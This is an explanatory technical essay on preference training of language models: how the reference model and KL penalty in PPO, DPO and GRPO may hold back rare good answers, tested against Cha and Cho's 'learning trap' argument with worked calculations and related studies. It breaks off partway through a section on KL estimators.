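# Learning traps in preference optimisation: how a reference model can hold back answers it rarely or never produces

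## How preference training uses a reference model

Preference training is a stage of building a language model in which developers push the model toward answers that people, or another model standing in for people, prefer. Most methods compare the model in training with a second, frozen model, called the reference model, and discourage it from moving too far away. In *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, Cha and Cho (2025) argued that a reference model that has lost some desirable kind of answer creates two traps. Training rarely samples the lost answer (the sampling trap), and the comparison with the reference then discourages the model from learning it (the learning trap). They were concerned with reference models produced by distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one and tends to prune rare answers. Such a reference model has low recall, or coverage, which is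 the share of the range of desirable answers to which it gives appreciable probability.

Whether the traps are real, and how deep they go, depends on details of the training objective that a verbal summary blurs.

### From predicting text to ranking answers

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products get small very fast, so researchers work with natural logarithms, which let them add the tokens' log-probabilities instead of multiplying probabilities. Log-probabilities are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat means the probabilities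 differ by a factor of about 2.72.

A model that has only been trained on web text mostly just continues the text it is given. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which such a model may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. To make it answer questions instead, developers use supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. The model then replies that the capital is Paris.

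Good demonstrations are expensive to write, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. The next stage therefore trains on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers, and a judgment of which answer is better. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI recipe behind the first ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and another 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning that followed. Newer recipes use about a million pairs.

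A verdict on one pair says nothing about other answers, so the classic recipe first fits a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number r for each answer. The link between those numbers and the verdicts is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired comparisons:

> P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. An answer whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of comparisons, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. Training the reward model means minimising −log σ(r of the winner − r of the loser) over all pairs.

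### The objective, and the policy that maximises it

Reinforcement learning calls the model in training the policy: a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives answer y and ref(y) for the probability under the reference model, leaving out the prompt, which stays fixed throughout. The standard objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, is expected reward minus a penalty:

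> J(π) = average of r(y) − β · KL(π ‖ ref)
>
> KL(π ‖ ref) = average of log( π(y) / ref(y) )

Both averages are over answers that the policy produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and this direction of it is called reverse KL. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers instead and behaves differently. The penalty grows when the policy puts probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference. The coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty relative to the reward, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference to gain reward.

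A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. Rafailov and colleagues describe the penalty as a way to keep the policy producing such text and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The usual algorithm for maximising J is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. The policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the trainer subtracts β · log(π(y)/ref(y)) from the score. PPO then raises the probability of answers whose adjusted score is higher than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy from its previous version. That previous version changes as training proceeds, whereas the reference model, as Cha and Cho stress, normally stays fixed.

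The objective has an exact solution, and it takes only a few lines to find. Put everything under one average and divide by −β:

> −J(π)/β = average of log( π(y) / ( ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in the denominator, except that the denominator does not sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z and divide by it:

> tilt(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

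Now tilt(y) is a proper probability distribution, and the objective becomes

> −J(π)/β = KL(π ‖ tilt) − log Z

Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. So J is largest when π equals tilt.

Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of his course on post-training, calls this distribution the reward-tilted reference; "tilted optimum" is a convenient short name. It starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with reward. The effect is easiest to read off the odds between two answers:

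> tilt(B)/tilt(A) = ref(B)/ref(A) · exp( (r(B) − r(A))/β )

With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies the odds by 2.72. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 22,000. The reference model's probabilities therefore always affect the best policy, but rewards can outweigh them, and how easily depends heavily on β and on the scale of the rewards. The formula describes only the best policy, not whether a training run that has to discover good answers by sampling will ever reach it.

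### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, is the method that Rafailov and colleagues built on this formula, and it needs neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Their idea was to run the formula backwards. Take logarithms of the tilted optimum and solve for the reward:

> r(y) = β · log( tilt(y) / ref(y) ) + β · log Z

Z is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible text. But the Bradley-Terry model only uses the difference between two rewards, and β · log Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. Writing w for the winner of a pair and l for the loser:

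> P(w beats l) = σ( β · log( tilt(w)/ref(w) ) − β · log( tilt(l)/ref(l) ) )

The last step puts the policy in the place of tilt and adjusts it until the recorded verdicts are as probable as possible. Regrouping the four log-probabilities, so that the policy's two stand together and the reference model's two stand together, gives the form that matters most for the argument about traps:

> loss = −log σ( β · (policy margin − reference margin) )
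>
> policy margin = log π(w) − log π(l)
>
> reference margin = log ref(w) − log ref(l)

The code that Rafailov and colleagues published computes the loss in just this order, with β = 0.1 as the default.

Suppose the reference model gives the winner a log-probability of −40 and the loser −38. The reference margin is −2, so the loser is about 7 times as likely as the winner under the reference model. The policy starts out identical to the reference model, so the difference between their margins is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. Every pair starts at this loss, however badly the reference model ranks it. After some updates, the policy might give the winner −41 and the loser −42. The policy margin is now +1, the difference is 3, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.55.

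The preferred answer became less likely during training. In *Lecture 6* of the same course, Lambert describes this as a known weakness of DPO. The loss depends on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall while the preferred answer loses probability, as long as the rejected one loses more. In theory, PPO and DPO have the same tilted optimum. But with a finite set of pairs, DPO gets direct evidence only about the answers in those pairs, and its effect on all other text depends on how the network generalises.

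### One model, three jobs

In the textbook version, a single supervised fine-tuned model has three roles. It generates the answers that people compare, it is the starting point for training the policy, and it is the anchor, the fixed model in the penalty or in the reference margin. Descriptions of the method often use "the reference model" for all three roles, which is harmless until someone has to work out why training went wrong.

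Different models can easily fill these roles. Only one of the three experiments in the original DPO paper used the same model for all of them. In that experiment, a fine-tuned GPT-2-large wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 film review openings, and a sentiment classifier ranked them, giving six preference pairs per opening. The other two experiments reused existing preference data.

| Setting | Generates the answers | Starting point | Anchor |
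|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, usual recipe | the policy itself, as it changes | fine-tuned model | same fine-tuned model |
| DPO, film reviews | fine-tuned GPT-2-large | same model | same model |
| DPO, forum summaries | a different fine-tuned model, trained in a similar way | fine-tuned GPT-J | same as the starting point |
| DPO, dialogue | a large model of unknown identity | Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned on the winning answers | same as the starting point |

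Newer recipes often deliberately use answers from models other than the one being trained. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, Lambert reports that the winning answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the losing ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The reference model is usually the fine-tuned model, but some developers use a checkpoint from an earlier round of reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, several 2026 recipes have no reference model because they drop the penalty.

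The starting point and the anchor, however, are the same model in every row of the table, which makes failures hard to diagnose. Suppose a model never learns to give some rare but good kind of answer. If the generator is at fault, adding such answers to the data, from human writers or another model, should help. If the starting point is at fault, the data may be fine, but the answer's probability has to rise a long way before the policy produces it on its own. If the anchor is at fault, as in the learning trap, a different reference model or a smaller β should help even with the same data and starting point. An experiment that swaps one fine-tuned model for another usually changes both the starting point and the anchor, and in PPO it also changes the generator, since the early policy is also the early generator.

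### Zero, tiny, and merely unseen

It also matters what it means for a model to have "lost" an answer.

If ref(y) were exactly zero, no reward could raise the answer's probability above zero, because the tilted optimum multiplies the reference probability by a finite factor. But a softmax exponentiates finite scores, which always gives positive numbers, so every token sequence has some probability under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues assume this in their theory, and Cha and Cho acknowledge that the probabilities of forgotten behaviours are low but rarely exactly zero. Exact zeros can still arise when the reference model is used to generate answers. Common sampling settings, such as top-k and top-p, discard the least likely tokens at each step, so a sampler may be unable to produce an answer to which the same model, used as the anchor, assigns a small positive probability.

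Then there are answers that simply did not turn up. A toy case with one prompt and two possible answers makes the difference concrete:

| | Reference probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.999999 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0.000001 | 1 |

B is the better answer, but the reference model assigns it a probability of one in a million, or a log-probability of −13.8 nats. Each letter can stand for a family of texts that all earn the same reward. It makes sense to read the example this way because any particular paragraph, even an ordinary one, has a probability far below one in a million.

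Draw 100,000 answers from the reference model, enough for 50,000 preference pairs. The chance that a single draw misses B is 0.999999, so the chance that at least one draw hits it is

> 1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 1 − exp(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Nine times out of ten, a data set of that size contains no trace of B. To have a 95% chance of meeting it even once would take about three million draws.

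An answer's absence from the sample is thus weak evidence of how low its probability is. An answer with a probability of one in 100,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in the 100,000 draws, and an answer at one in a billion will almost certainly not appear. If both are missing, nobody could tell them apart from the data set alone. The penalty still differs between them because it depends on log-probabilities, and one in a million and one in a billion are 6.9 nats apart. Anyone with access to the reference model can calculate an answer's probability without waiting for it to appear, by feeding the model the answer and adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. PPO and DPO do this with every answer they train on.

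## Two ways a missing answer stays missing

In September 2025, Cha and Cho, both at New York University, criticised how developers build small models. They write that developers usually distil first and run preference training afterwards, because small models cost less to train and distilled models are easy to get. The distilled model then becomes the reference model. Cha and Cho want developers to run preference training on the larger model first and then distil it.

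The website of ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, lists the paper with a revised abstract but no track, so it is unclear whether the paper belongs to the main conference or a side event. In the new abstract, Cha and Cho keep the same thesis but write of "distributional coverage" instead of recall, and describe the lost answers as target capabilities instead of rare yet desirable behaviours.

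Distillation prunes rare answers, the sampling trap keeps them out of the training data, and the learning trap makes it harder for the model to learn from any that get in. Any one of these steps could fail while the others hold, so each needs separate evidence.

### What distillation does to rare answers

The evidence about distillation comes mostly from an earlier paper. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Knowledge Distillation Works in Generative Models*, wanted to know why small models that imitate larger ones often write better text than small models trained directly on data. Their explanation is that the small model gives up coverage in exchange for quality. They measure the exchange with two averages:

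> precision = average of log truth(y), over answers y that the model produces
>
> recall = average of log model(y), over answers y drawn from the truth

Here "truth" is the distribution the model should imitate. The scores are usually negative, and higher is better. A model can get high precision by repeatedly producing one very likely kind of text. To get high recall, it has to give reasonable probability to everything the truth produces, even if it also produces some rubbish.

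In Cha and Cho's simplest test, the true data form eight separate clusters of points on a plane, and the small model is a single Gaussian, a bell-shaped blob that cannot fit all eight. Trained directly on the data, the small model centres on the middle of the plane, where there are almost no points. Its precision is −20.26 and its recall is −2.64. For the distilled version, they fitted a teacher made of four Gaussians, with weights of 0.15, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.33. They then sharpened the teacher by raising the weights to a power and rescaling them to sum to one. At a power of 100, practically every sample comes from the Gaussian with the largest weight. A small model trained on those samples has a precision of −0.70 and a recall of −42.45. Its points are plausible, but they all come from one side of the plane.

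A power of 100 is extreme, but the light components almost disappear at much lower powers. At a power of 10, the heaviest blob would already supply 88% of the samples and the lightest about 0.03%.

In language models, a sampling temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature before applying the softmax, which shifts probability towards tokens that were already likely. At a temperature of 0.8, a token that was 100 times less likely than the most likely token becomes about 316 times less likely. That is an extra factor of about 3.16 per token, so an answer that needs five such tokens becomes less likely by a further factor of about 316.

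Cha and Cho used SmolLM2 1.7B, a small open model, as the ground truth and sampled 10 million texts from it, all beginning with the word "The". They trained a teacher with 360 million parameters on these texts, had it generate 10 million texts at each of four temperatures, and trained a new student with 135 million parameters on each set. They also trained one student directly on texts from SmolLM2 1.7B.

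| What the student learned from | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The truth's own texts | −5.60 | −4.01 |
| Teacher at temperature 1.0 | −4.52 | −4.05 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.95 | −3.73 | −4.09 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.875 | −2.24 | −4.24 |
| Teacher at temperature 0.8 | −0.79 | −4.35 |

The trade-off appears at every temperature. At 1.0, though, recall drops by only 0.03, so sharpening causes most of the loss and imitation itself very little. At 0.95, the temperature Cha and Cho later used to make their low-recall reference model, the drop is 0.07. These figures are presumably averages per token, since a text of several hundred tokens would otherwise score far lower. If so, small drops add up, and 0.07 per token becomes 7 nats over 100 tokens.

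Recall is an average over what the truth produces, so rare answers barely affect it. Suppose the truth gives some kind of answer once in 1,000 cases, and a distilled model gives it once in a million but is otherwise faithful. The model has almost lost that kind of answer, yet its recall over whole answers has fallen by only about 0.006 nats. A drop in recall also doesn't show which answers went missing or whether anybody wanted them. The experiments with clusters show directly that distillation can delete a particular region. The recall table makes this likely for language models too, but doesn't show it for any particular behaviour. Cha and Cho also point out that their language-model tests cover only pretraining, while developers often distil at later stages too.

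### Why a rare answer is slow to learn

PPO's policy normally starts as a copy of the reference model and produces its own training data, so an answer that is rare under the reference is just as rare in the early data. Cha and Cho add that a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference, so the answer stays rare into the middle of training. They say the same applies to fixed sets of preference pairs if the model that wrote the answers was itself trained under a strong penalty. Data written by people or by an unrelated model may not have this problem.

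One might think that enough samples would solve it. They help less than one would hope, because of how reward turns into updates. Take the simplest policy, a table with one adjustable score per answer, and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities. Raising B's score by a small amount h raises π(B) by h · π(B) · (1 − π(B)) and lowers the probability of every other answer y by h · π(B) · π(y). Both changes contain the factor π(B). Multiply each change by the reward of its answer, add them all up, and divide by h:

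> slope of average reward with respect to B's score = π(B) · ( r(B) − R )

R is the policy's average reward. This slope is the exact policy gradient for B's score, with no penalty or sampling noise, and it is proportional to B's current probability.

In the two-answer example, B starts at a probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1, while A earns 0. The slope starts at about 0.000001 and is 0.25 when B reaches a probability of one half. With a learning rate of 1, and with A's score falling as B's rises, B takes about 500,000 steps to reach one half and about 50 more to reach 99%. Half of the 500,000 steps are spent going from one in a million to two in a million. An answer that starts at one in a billion takes about a thousand times as long.

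An actual training run has to estimate the slope from samples. With batches of 1,000 answers, B turns up in roughly one batch in a thousand, and the other batches contain no direct evidence about it. When B does turn up, that single draw pushes its score up hard, but the average over many batches is the same tiny slope. The rarity of B in the data and the slowness of the exact gradient are therefore the same obstacle, because the factor π(B) in the gradient is how often B gets drawn.

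Supervised fine-tuning on a written example of B has no such factor. It raises log π(B), whose slope with respect to B's score is 1 − π(B), or almost 1 at the start. With the same learning rate, B's probability rises from one in a million to one half in about 7 steps.

Unlike the entries in a table, a neural network's answers share parameters, so training on a common answer that resembles B may raise or lower B's probability. The step counts therefore don't predict how many steps a language model would need, but they show that a policy can be very slow to find a better answer even when nothing ties it to the reference.

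Psychologists had already used the term "learning trap" for something closer to the sampling trap. Denrell and March (2001) described the hot stove effect, in which a person has a bad experience with an option, stops choosing it, and so never finds out that it is usually good. Rich and Gureckis (2018) used "learning trap" for the stable false beliefs that can result. A language model can get stuck without a false belief, just because an answer's starting probability is low.

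### How to tell which trap is at work

Cha and Cho attribute the learning trap to the loss itself. They argue that in PPO the penalty on an answer grows without limit as its probability under the reference model approaches zero, and that in DPO a pair produces almost no update when its preferred answer is rare under the reference model. If either effect is real, removing the comparison with the reference model should eliminate it.

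For PPO that means running with β = 0. This removes the penalty, and with it any learning trap, but the policy still starts from the same fine-tuned model and still has to sample B itself. If B stays missing even though the reward model scores it highly, the reference model in the penalty can't be the cause, but the sampling trap can.

The way to remove the comparison with the reference model in DPO is to delete the reference margin and keep β. Setting β to zero would stop the model from learning, because β multiplies both the policy margin and the reference margin, so the loss would be the same whatever the policy does.

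The opposite test leaves the reference in place and supplies good answers from outside. With DPO, an experimenter can simply add pairs in which the winning answer is a B written by a person or another model. PPO trains on the policy's own answers, so the experimenter would first have to fine-tune the policy on examples of B until it produces B often, while leaving the reference unchanged. If the probability of B falls again during PPO although the reward model still scores B higher, the penalty is a plausible cause.

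| | Comparison with the reference on | Comparison off |
|---|---|---|
| Training uses only the policy's own answers | both traps possible | sampling trap only |
| Good answers come from outside as well | learning trap only | neither |

Identifying a learning trap requires both tests. If a run with β = 0 finds B and a run with the usual penalty does not, the cause may be a learning trap, or the penalty may have kept the policy so close to the reference that it never tried B. Only a run in which B is plentiful and the penalty is still on shows whether the comparison with the reference holds B back.

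Cha and Cho varied β but describe no run with β = 0, and for the version of DPO with a fixed data set, they drew the pairs from the reference model itself. Their results can therefore show that a low-recall starting model does worse, but not how much each trap contributes.

### Other ways for good answers to disappear

Good answers can also lose probability for reasons unrelated to a low-recall reference. For example, DPO is known to tend to make preferred answers less likely, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2025) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They trained models with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers, which ruled out conflicting examples and long texts as causes. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".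 In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) show in *Rethinking DPO* that driving the rejected answer's probability to zero is enough to minimise the DPO loss, whatever happens to the preferred answer. Any probability the preferred answer loses then goes to texts outside the pair.

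Razin and colleagues show that where the probability goes depends on the geometry of the network. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well this vector matches another vector that represents the text so far. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the text's vector toward the difference between the two token vectors. If the tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remainder may point toward a very different token, such as "Yes". Their analysis covers a family of losses built on the gap between two log-probabilities. The effect does not require a reference model that disfavours the preferred answer, or a preferred answer that is rare. In this example, "No" started with a probability of 0.85 and was in every training pair. More examples of the same kind would not help, but removing pairs with very similar answers did help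 in their experiments on refusals.

Collapse is a loss of variety, in which the policy ends up repeating a few high-scoring answers. In Cha and Cho's PPO runs, the average reward kept rising, but its spread eventually fell sharply because the model had begun to repeat near-identical sentences. They chose checkpoints from before that point. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, blame the standard objective, which they say "incentivizes degenerate, deterministic solutions". This is a clear danger at β = 0, where nothing in the objective rewards variety. With a positive β, the tilted optimum keeps some probability on every answer, though a small β can leave very little. The data may also contribute. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues trace much of the collapse to annotators who systematically prefer familiar text. Lowering β can help distinguish collapse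 from a learning trap, because it should weaken the trap but tends to make collapse worse.

PPO's ratio clipping is the easiest of these to mistake for an effect of the reference model. For each answer, PPO computes the ratio between its probability under the updated policy and its probability under the policy that produced the batch. Once a rewarded answer's ratio exceeds a limit, often 1.2, training on that answer stops raising its probability until the next batch. In one round, an answer at 50% can rise to about 60%, while one at one in a million can rise to only about 1.2 in a million. B would then need about 72 rounds to reach one half, and would have to be sampled in every round. (Language-model trainers usually apply the limit to each token, so longer answers can climb faster.) The limit is relative to the policy that produced the batch, so changing the reference model or setting β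 = 0 would not remove it.

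## The learning trap in PPO

PPO tries to raise the reward that remains after it subtracts the penalty, and Cha and Cho build their argument on that adjusted reward:

> adjusted reward of y = r(y) − β · log( π(y) / ref(y) )

Distillation can make a good answer very unlikely under the reference model. As the answer's reference probability falls toward zero, the logarithm grows without limit, so the adjusted reward goes to minus infinity however highly the reward model scores the answer. Cha and Cho conclude that PPO penalises exploration toward the answer and confines the policy to the limited range of its reference model. They expect that the penalty can overwhelm the reward at any practical value of β, even when the reference probability is tiny but not zero.

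The limit is correct, but it assumes π(y) stays fixed as ref(y) shrinks. The policy usually starts as a copy of the reference model, so an answer with probability one in a million under the reference has the same probability under the policy. The ratio π(y)/ref(y) is then 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the penalty starts at zero however rare the answer is.

### The penalty grows only as the answer does

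Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, derived the exact gradient of the reverse-KL penalty. It acts on each sampled answer with a strength of β · log(π(y)/ref(y)), which they describe as a restoring force. Like a spring, the penalty pulls harder the further an answer's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model, and it does not pull at all at the starting point.

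In the two-answer example, where B starts at one in a million and earns a reward of 1 against A's 0, B's adjusted reward falls as its probability rises:

| Probability of B under the policy | Penalty on B at β = 0.1 | Adjusted reward of B at β = 0.1 | Adjusted reward of B at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (start) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.00001 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
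| 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.022 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | −0.31 | 0.34 |
| 0.998 | 1.38 | −0.38 | 0.31 |

PPO raises B's probability as long as B's adjusted reward is higher than A's, and A's stays close to zero until B is common. So the first step toward B is exactly as large as it would be with no penalty, and the second is almost as large. At β = 0.1, doubling B's probability from one to two in a million lowers its adjusted reward by only 0.07.

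For the simplest policy, with one adjustable score per answer, the penalty barely lengthens the wait either. At β = 0.05, B takes about 530,000 exact gradient steps to reach a probability of one half, compared with about 500,000 without a penalty. Nearly all of that wait comes from B's low probability under the policy, which is the sampling trap.

The objective J has no point where training would get stuck on the way to something better, although the word "trap" also suggests one. Average reward is a linear function of the policy's probabilities and the KL divergence is convex, so J has a single peak and no dip between the starting point and that peak. This holds for the probabilities themselves, but a neural network's answers share parameters, so nothing guarantees a smooth climb when training one. Even with a single peak, the penalty can put that peak at a point where B is still rare.

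### How rare is too rare

The peak is the tilted optimum, and its formula gives B's final probability directly. The last column shows the same calculation for an answer that starts a thousand times rarer.

| β | Factor by which the reward multiplies B's odds | Final probability of B, from one in a million | Final probability, from one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0000027 | 0.0000000027 |
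| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 | 0.00000015 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.022 | 0.000022 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.998 | 0.33 |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | 0.99999 | 0.99 |

At β = 0.2 the policy practically never gives the better answer, and at β = 0.05 it gives almost nothing else. The two answers are equally likely when reward divided by β equals 13.8, the number of nats by which the reference model favours A. In general, B ends up more likely than A if

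> ( r(B) − r(A) ) / β > log( ref(A) / ref(B) )

With a reward of 1, the switch happens abruptly at β = 0.072. B's final probability rises from 10% at β = 0.086 to 90% at β = 0.062. A developer who changes β by a factor of two between runs could easily see B missing from one run and dominant in the next.

Rarity matters much less than one would expect from the limit argument, because only its logarithm enters the condition. Making B a thousand times rarer lowers the β at which the switch happens from 0.072 to 0.048. The penalty grows by 2.3β each time B becomes ten times rarer, so "explodes" is a strong word for Cha and Cho to use.

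Whether a practical β falls on the wrong side of the switch depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs a lot between projects. *PrAg-PO* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, treats β = 0.04 as a strong setting. TRL, Hugging Face's training library, originally used the same value for GRPO, a relative of PPO. With a plain reverse-KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, β = 0.04 would let the reward overcome a deficit of 25 nats, or odds of 72 billion to one.

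Cha and Cho's language-model runs used β = 0.7, which is far larger than 0.04, but their rewards went up to about 8.46. The maximum reward could therefore overcome about 12.1 nats. With that reward, an answer that starts at a probability of one in a million would end at about 15% if the competing answers had no reward. Smaller differences in reward would leave it much lower. The penalty can therefore hold back a rare answer in their setting, though not in many others.

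### When the policy starts ahead of its reference

Suppose the policy already gives B a probability of 0.5 when PPO begins, while the reference model gives it one in a million. The log-ratio is then 13.1 nats from the first step. At β = 0.1 the penalty on B is 1.31, more than its reward of 1, so its adjusted reward is −0.31, compared with 0.07 for A. PPO lowers B's probability until it reaches 0.022, the same value it rises to in an ordinary run. At β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.66, B's adjusted reward is still well above A's, and B's probability rises to 0.998.

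If a developer had taught the model to give B, PPO with β = 0.1 would undo most of that work, even though the reward model scored B as the better answer throughout. Cha and Cho's description fits this case best. Even here, B ends up about 22,000 times more likely than its one-in-a-million probability under the reference.

Three kinds of training run resemble this case:

- A developer fine-tunes the policy on good answers from people or from a stronger model, but keeps the older model as the reference.
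- The policy starts from a different checkpoint than the reference. A second round of reinforcement learning might start from the first round's result and keep the original fine-tuned model in the penalty.
- Training on other prompts raises B's probability on this one, because the network's answers share parameters, and carries it past its tilted optimum.

The pipeline that Cha and Cho criticise, which is not one of the first two, uses the distilled model as both the starting point and the reference, so the penalty starts at zero.

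Robotics has a well-documented example in which the policy and the reference are separate models. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) studied simulated walking and hand-manipulation tasks. A reference network learns to imitate expert demonstrations, and a reverse-KL penalty ties the policy to this network during training. For each situation, the reference outputs a bell curve over possible movements. Away from the demonstrations, the width of this curve collapsed toward zero, so the reference became extremely confident in the situations where it had the least data.

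One term in the penalty is the squared distance between the two models' preferred movements, divided by twice the squared width of the reference's curve. Making the curve ten times narrower makes this term a hundred times larger. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable and the final policies worse. A minimum width would keep the penalty from becoming extremely large, but they argue that the penalty would still pull the policy toward poor movements, because the reference needs to become less certain where it has no data. Performance improved when they replaced the reference with a model that does become less certain there.

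This is good evidence that an overconfident reference can damage learning through the penalty. It applies only loosely to language models, because a bell curve's log-probability falls with the square of the distance from its centre, while a softmax doesn't have to give unusual answers such low log-probabilities.

*When Do Gaussian Priors Fail?* (2026) gives an exact solution for a related case, in which the reference is a mixture of bell curves and the reward falls with the squared distance from a target point. The tilted optimum moves the centre of each curve part of the way toward the target. If the reward loses one point per unit of squared distance and β is 0.1, a curve with a variance of 0.05 moves halfway, and a curve with a variance of 0.005 moves only 9% of the way. For answers on a continuous scale, a strong penalty can therefore produce an answer between the old one and the good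 one, instead of a rare good answer.

### The part of the penalty that depends on the reference

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the objective that way:

> J(π) = average of [ r(y) − β · log π(y) + β · log ref(y) ]

The average of −log π(y) is the policy's entropy, which measures how varied its answers are. This part of the objective is a bonus for variety. Only the cross-entropy, the average of −log ref(y), depends on the reference model. If the reference gave every answer the same probability, the cross-entropy would be constant and only the bonus for variety would be left.

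Splitting the penalty this way shows that Cha and Cho are right that the reference model takes a fixed amount off B's reward. At β = 0.1, the cross-entropy part subtracts 0.1 × 13.8 = 1.38 throughout training. The limit argument leaves out the bonus from the entropy part, which offsets this while B is rare. At the start, B is so rare under the policy that the bonus is exactly 1.38, and the two cancel. When B reaches a probability of one half, the bonus is only 0.07, but the cross-entropy part still subtracts 1.38.

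The two parts don't need to have the same weight. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives them separate coefficients, and *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the reference probability then enters the optimum raised to the power of the cross-entropy weight divided by the entropy weight. Halving the cross-entropy weight to 0.05 while keeping the entropy weight at 0.1 makes this power 0.5, which turns B's reference odds of one in a million into one in a thousand. The reward still multiplies the odds by 22,000, so B's final probability is 0.96 instead of 0.022.

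A rare answer stays rare at every positive β if it earns the same reward as a common one. Suppose two methods both solve a mathematics problem and earn a reward of 1, but the reference model uses the first a million times as often as the second. The reward multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, so the tilted optimum keeps the ratio at a million to one. Lowering β doesn't change the ratio, because a smaller β only magnifies differences in reward. Using the unequal weights from the last example would reduce it to a thousand to one. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* identifies equal rewards as a common setting in which the target of training is itself concentrated on few answers. Whether that concentration counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants, since a policy that ignores the rare method loses variety but no reward.

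### Long answers

The log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so small differences between tokens add up fast. If each of 100 tokens is 13% less likely than its counterpart in a competing answer, the whole answer is about a million times less likely. For 1,000 tokens, a difference of 1.4% per token has the same effect. The reward usually doesn't grow with the length of the answer. For example, a program that checks solutions to a mathematics problem gives one point for a correct solution, whether it takes ten lines or two hundred.

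*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a version of this for reasoning models. If a policy departs systematically from its reference on a constant fraction of positions, the penalty grows at least linearly with the length of the reasoning. The paper presents this as a benefit, because the penalty discourages a degenerate shortcut in which the model abandons real reasoning to make its answers agree. But the penalty is summed over tokens, so it would grow in the same way for a useful new way of reasoning.

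How much length matters depends on where two answers differ. A refusal and a compliant answer usually diverge within the first few words, and either continuation may be likely under the reference model after that. The deficit then comes from those few tokens, however long the answer is. But if a style of writing is slightly less likely under the reference at every token, its deficit grows with length. In Cha and Cho's language-model runs, with texts of up to 128 tokens, the maximum reward could overcome a deficit of about 12.1 nats, or 0.09 nats per token over a full-length text. Tokens only 9% less likely than their counterparts would be enough to reach that limit.

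Looking at single texts can also easily overstate the problem, since even ordinary texts are extremely unlikely. The relevant comparison is between the total probability of all texts of the desired kind and the total for the competing kind, and a desirable kind of answer can usually be worded in a great many ways.

### How GRPO applies the penalty

Developers widely use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in 2024, to train models on mathematics and code. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average, whereas PPO trains a separate network to predict rewards. Cha and Cho name GRPO among the methods that share PPO's learning trap because it keeps the reverse-KL penalty. But GRPO applies that penalty differently from PPO.

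Nobody can compute the KL divergence of a language model exactly, since that would mean summing over every possible text. Trainers estimate it from the sampled answers. Three formulas are common, and each depends only on the ratio d = ref(y)/π(y):

> k1 = −log d
>
> k2 = ½ · (log d)²
>
> k3 = d − 1 − log d

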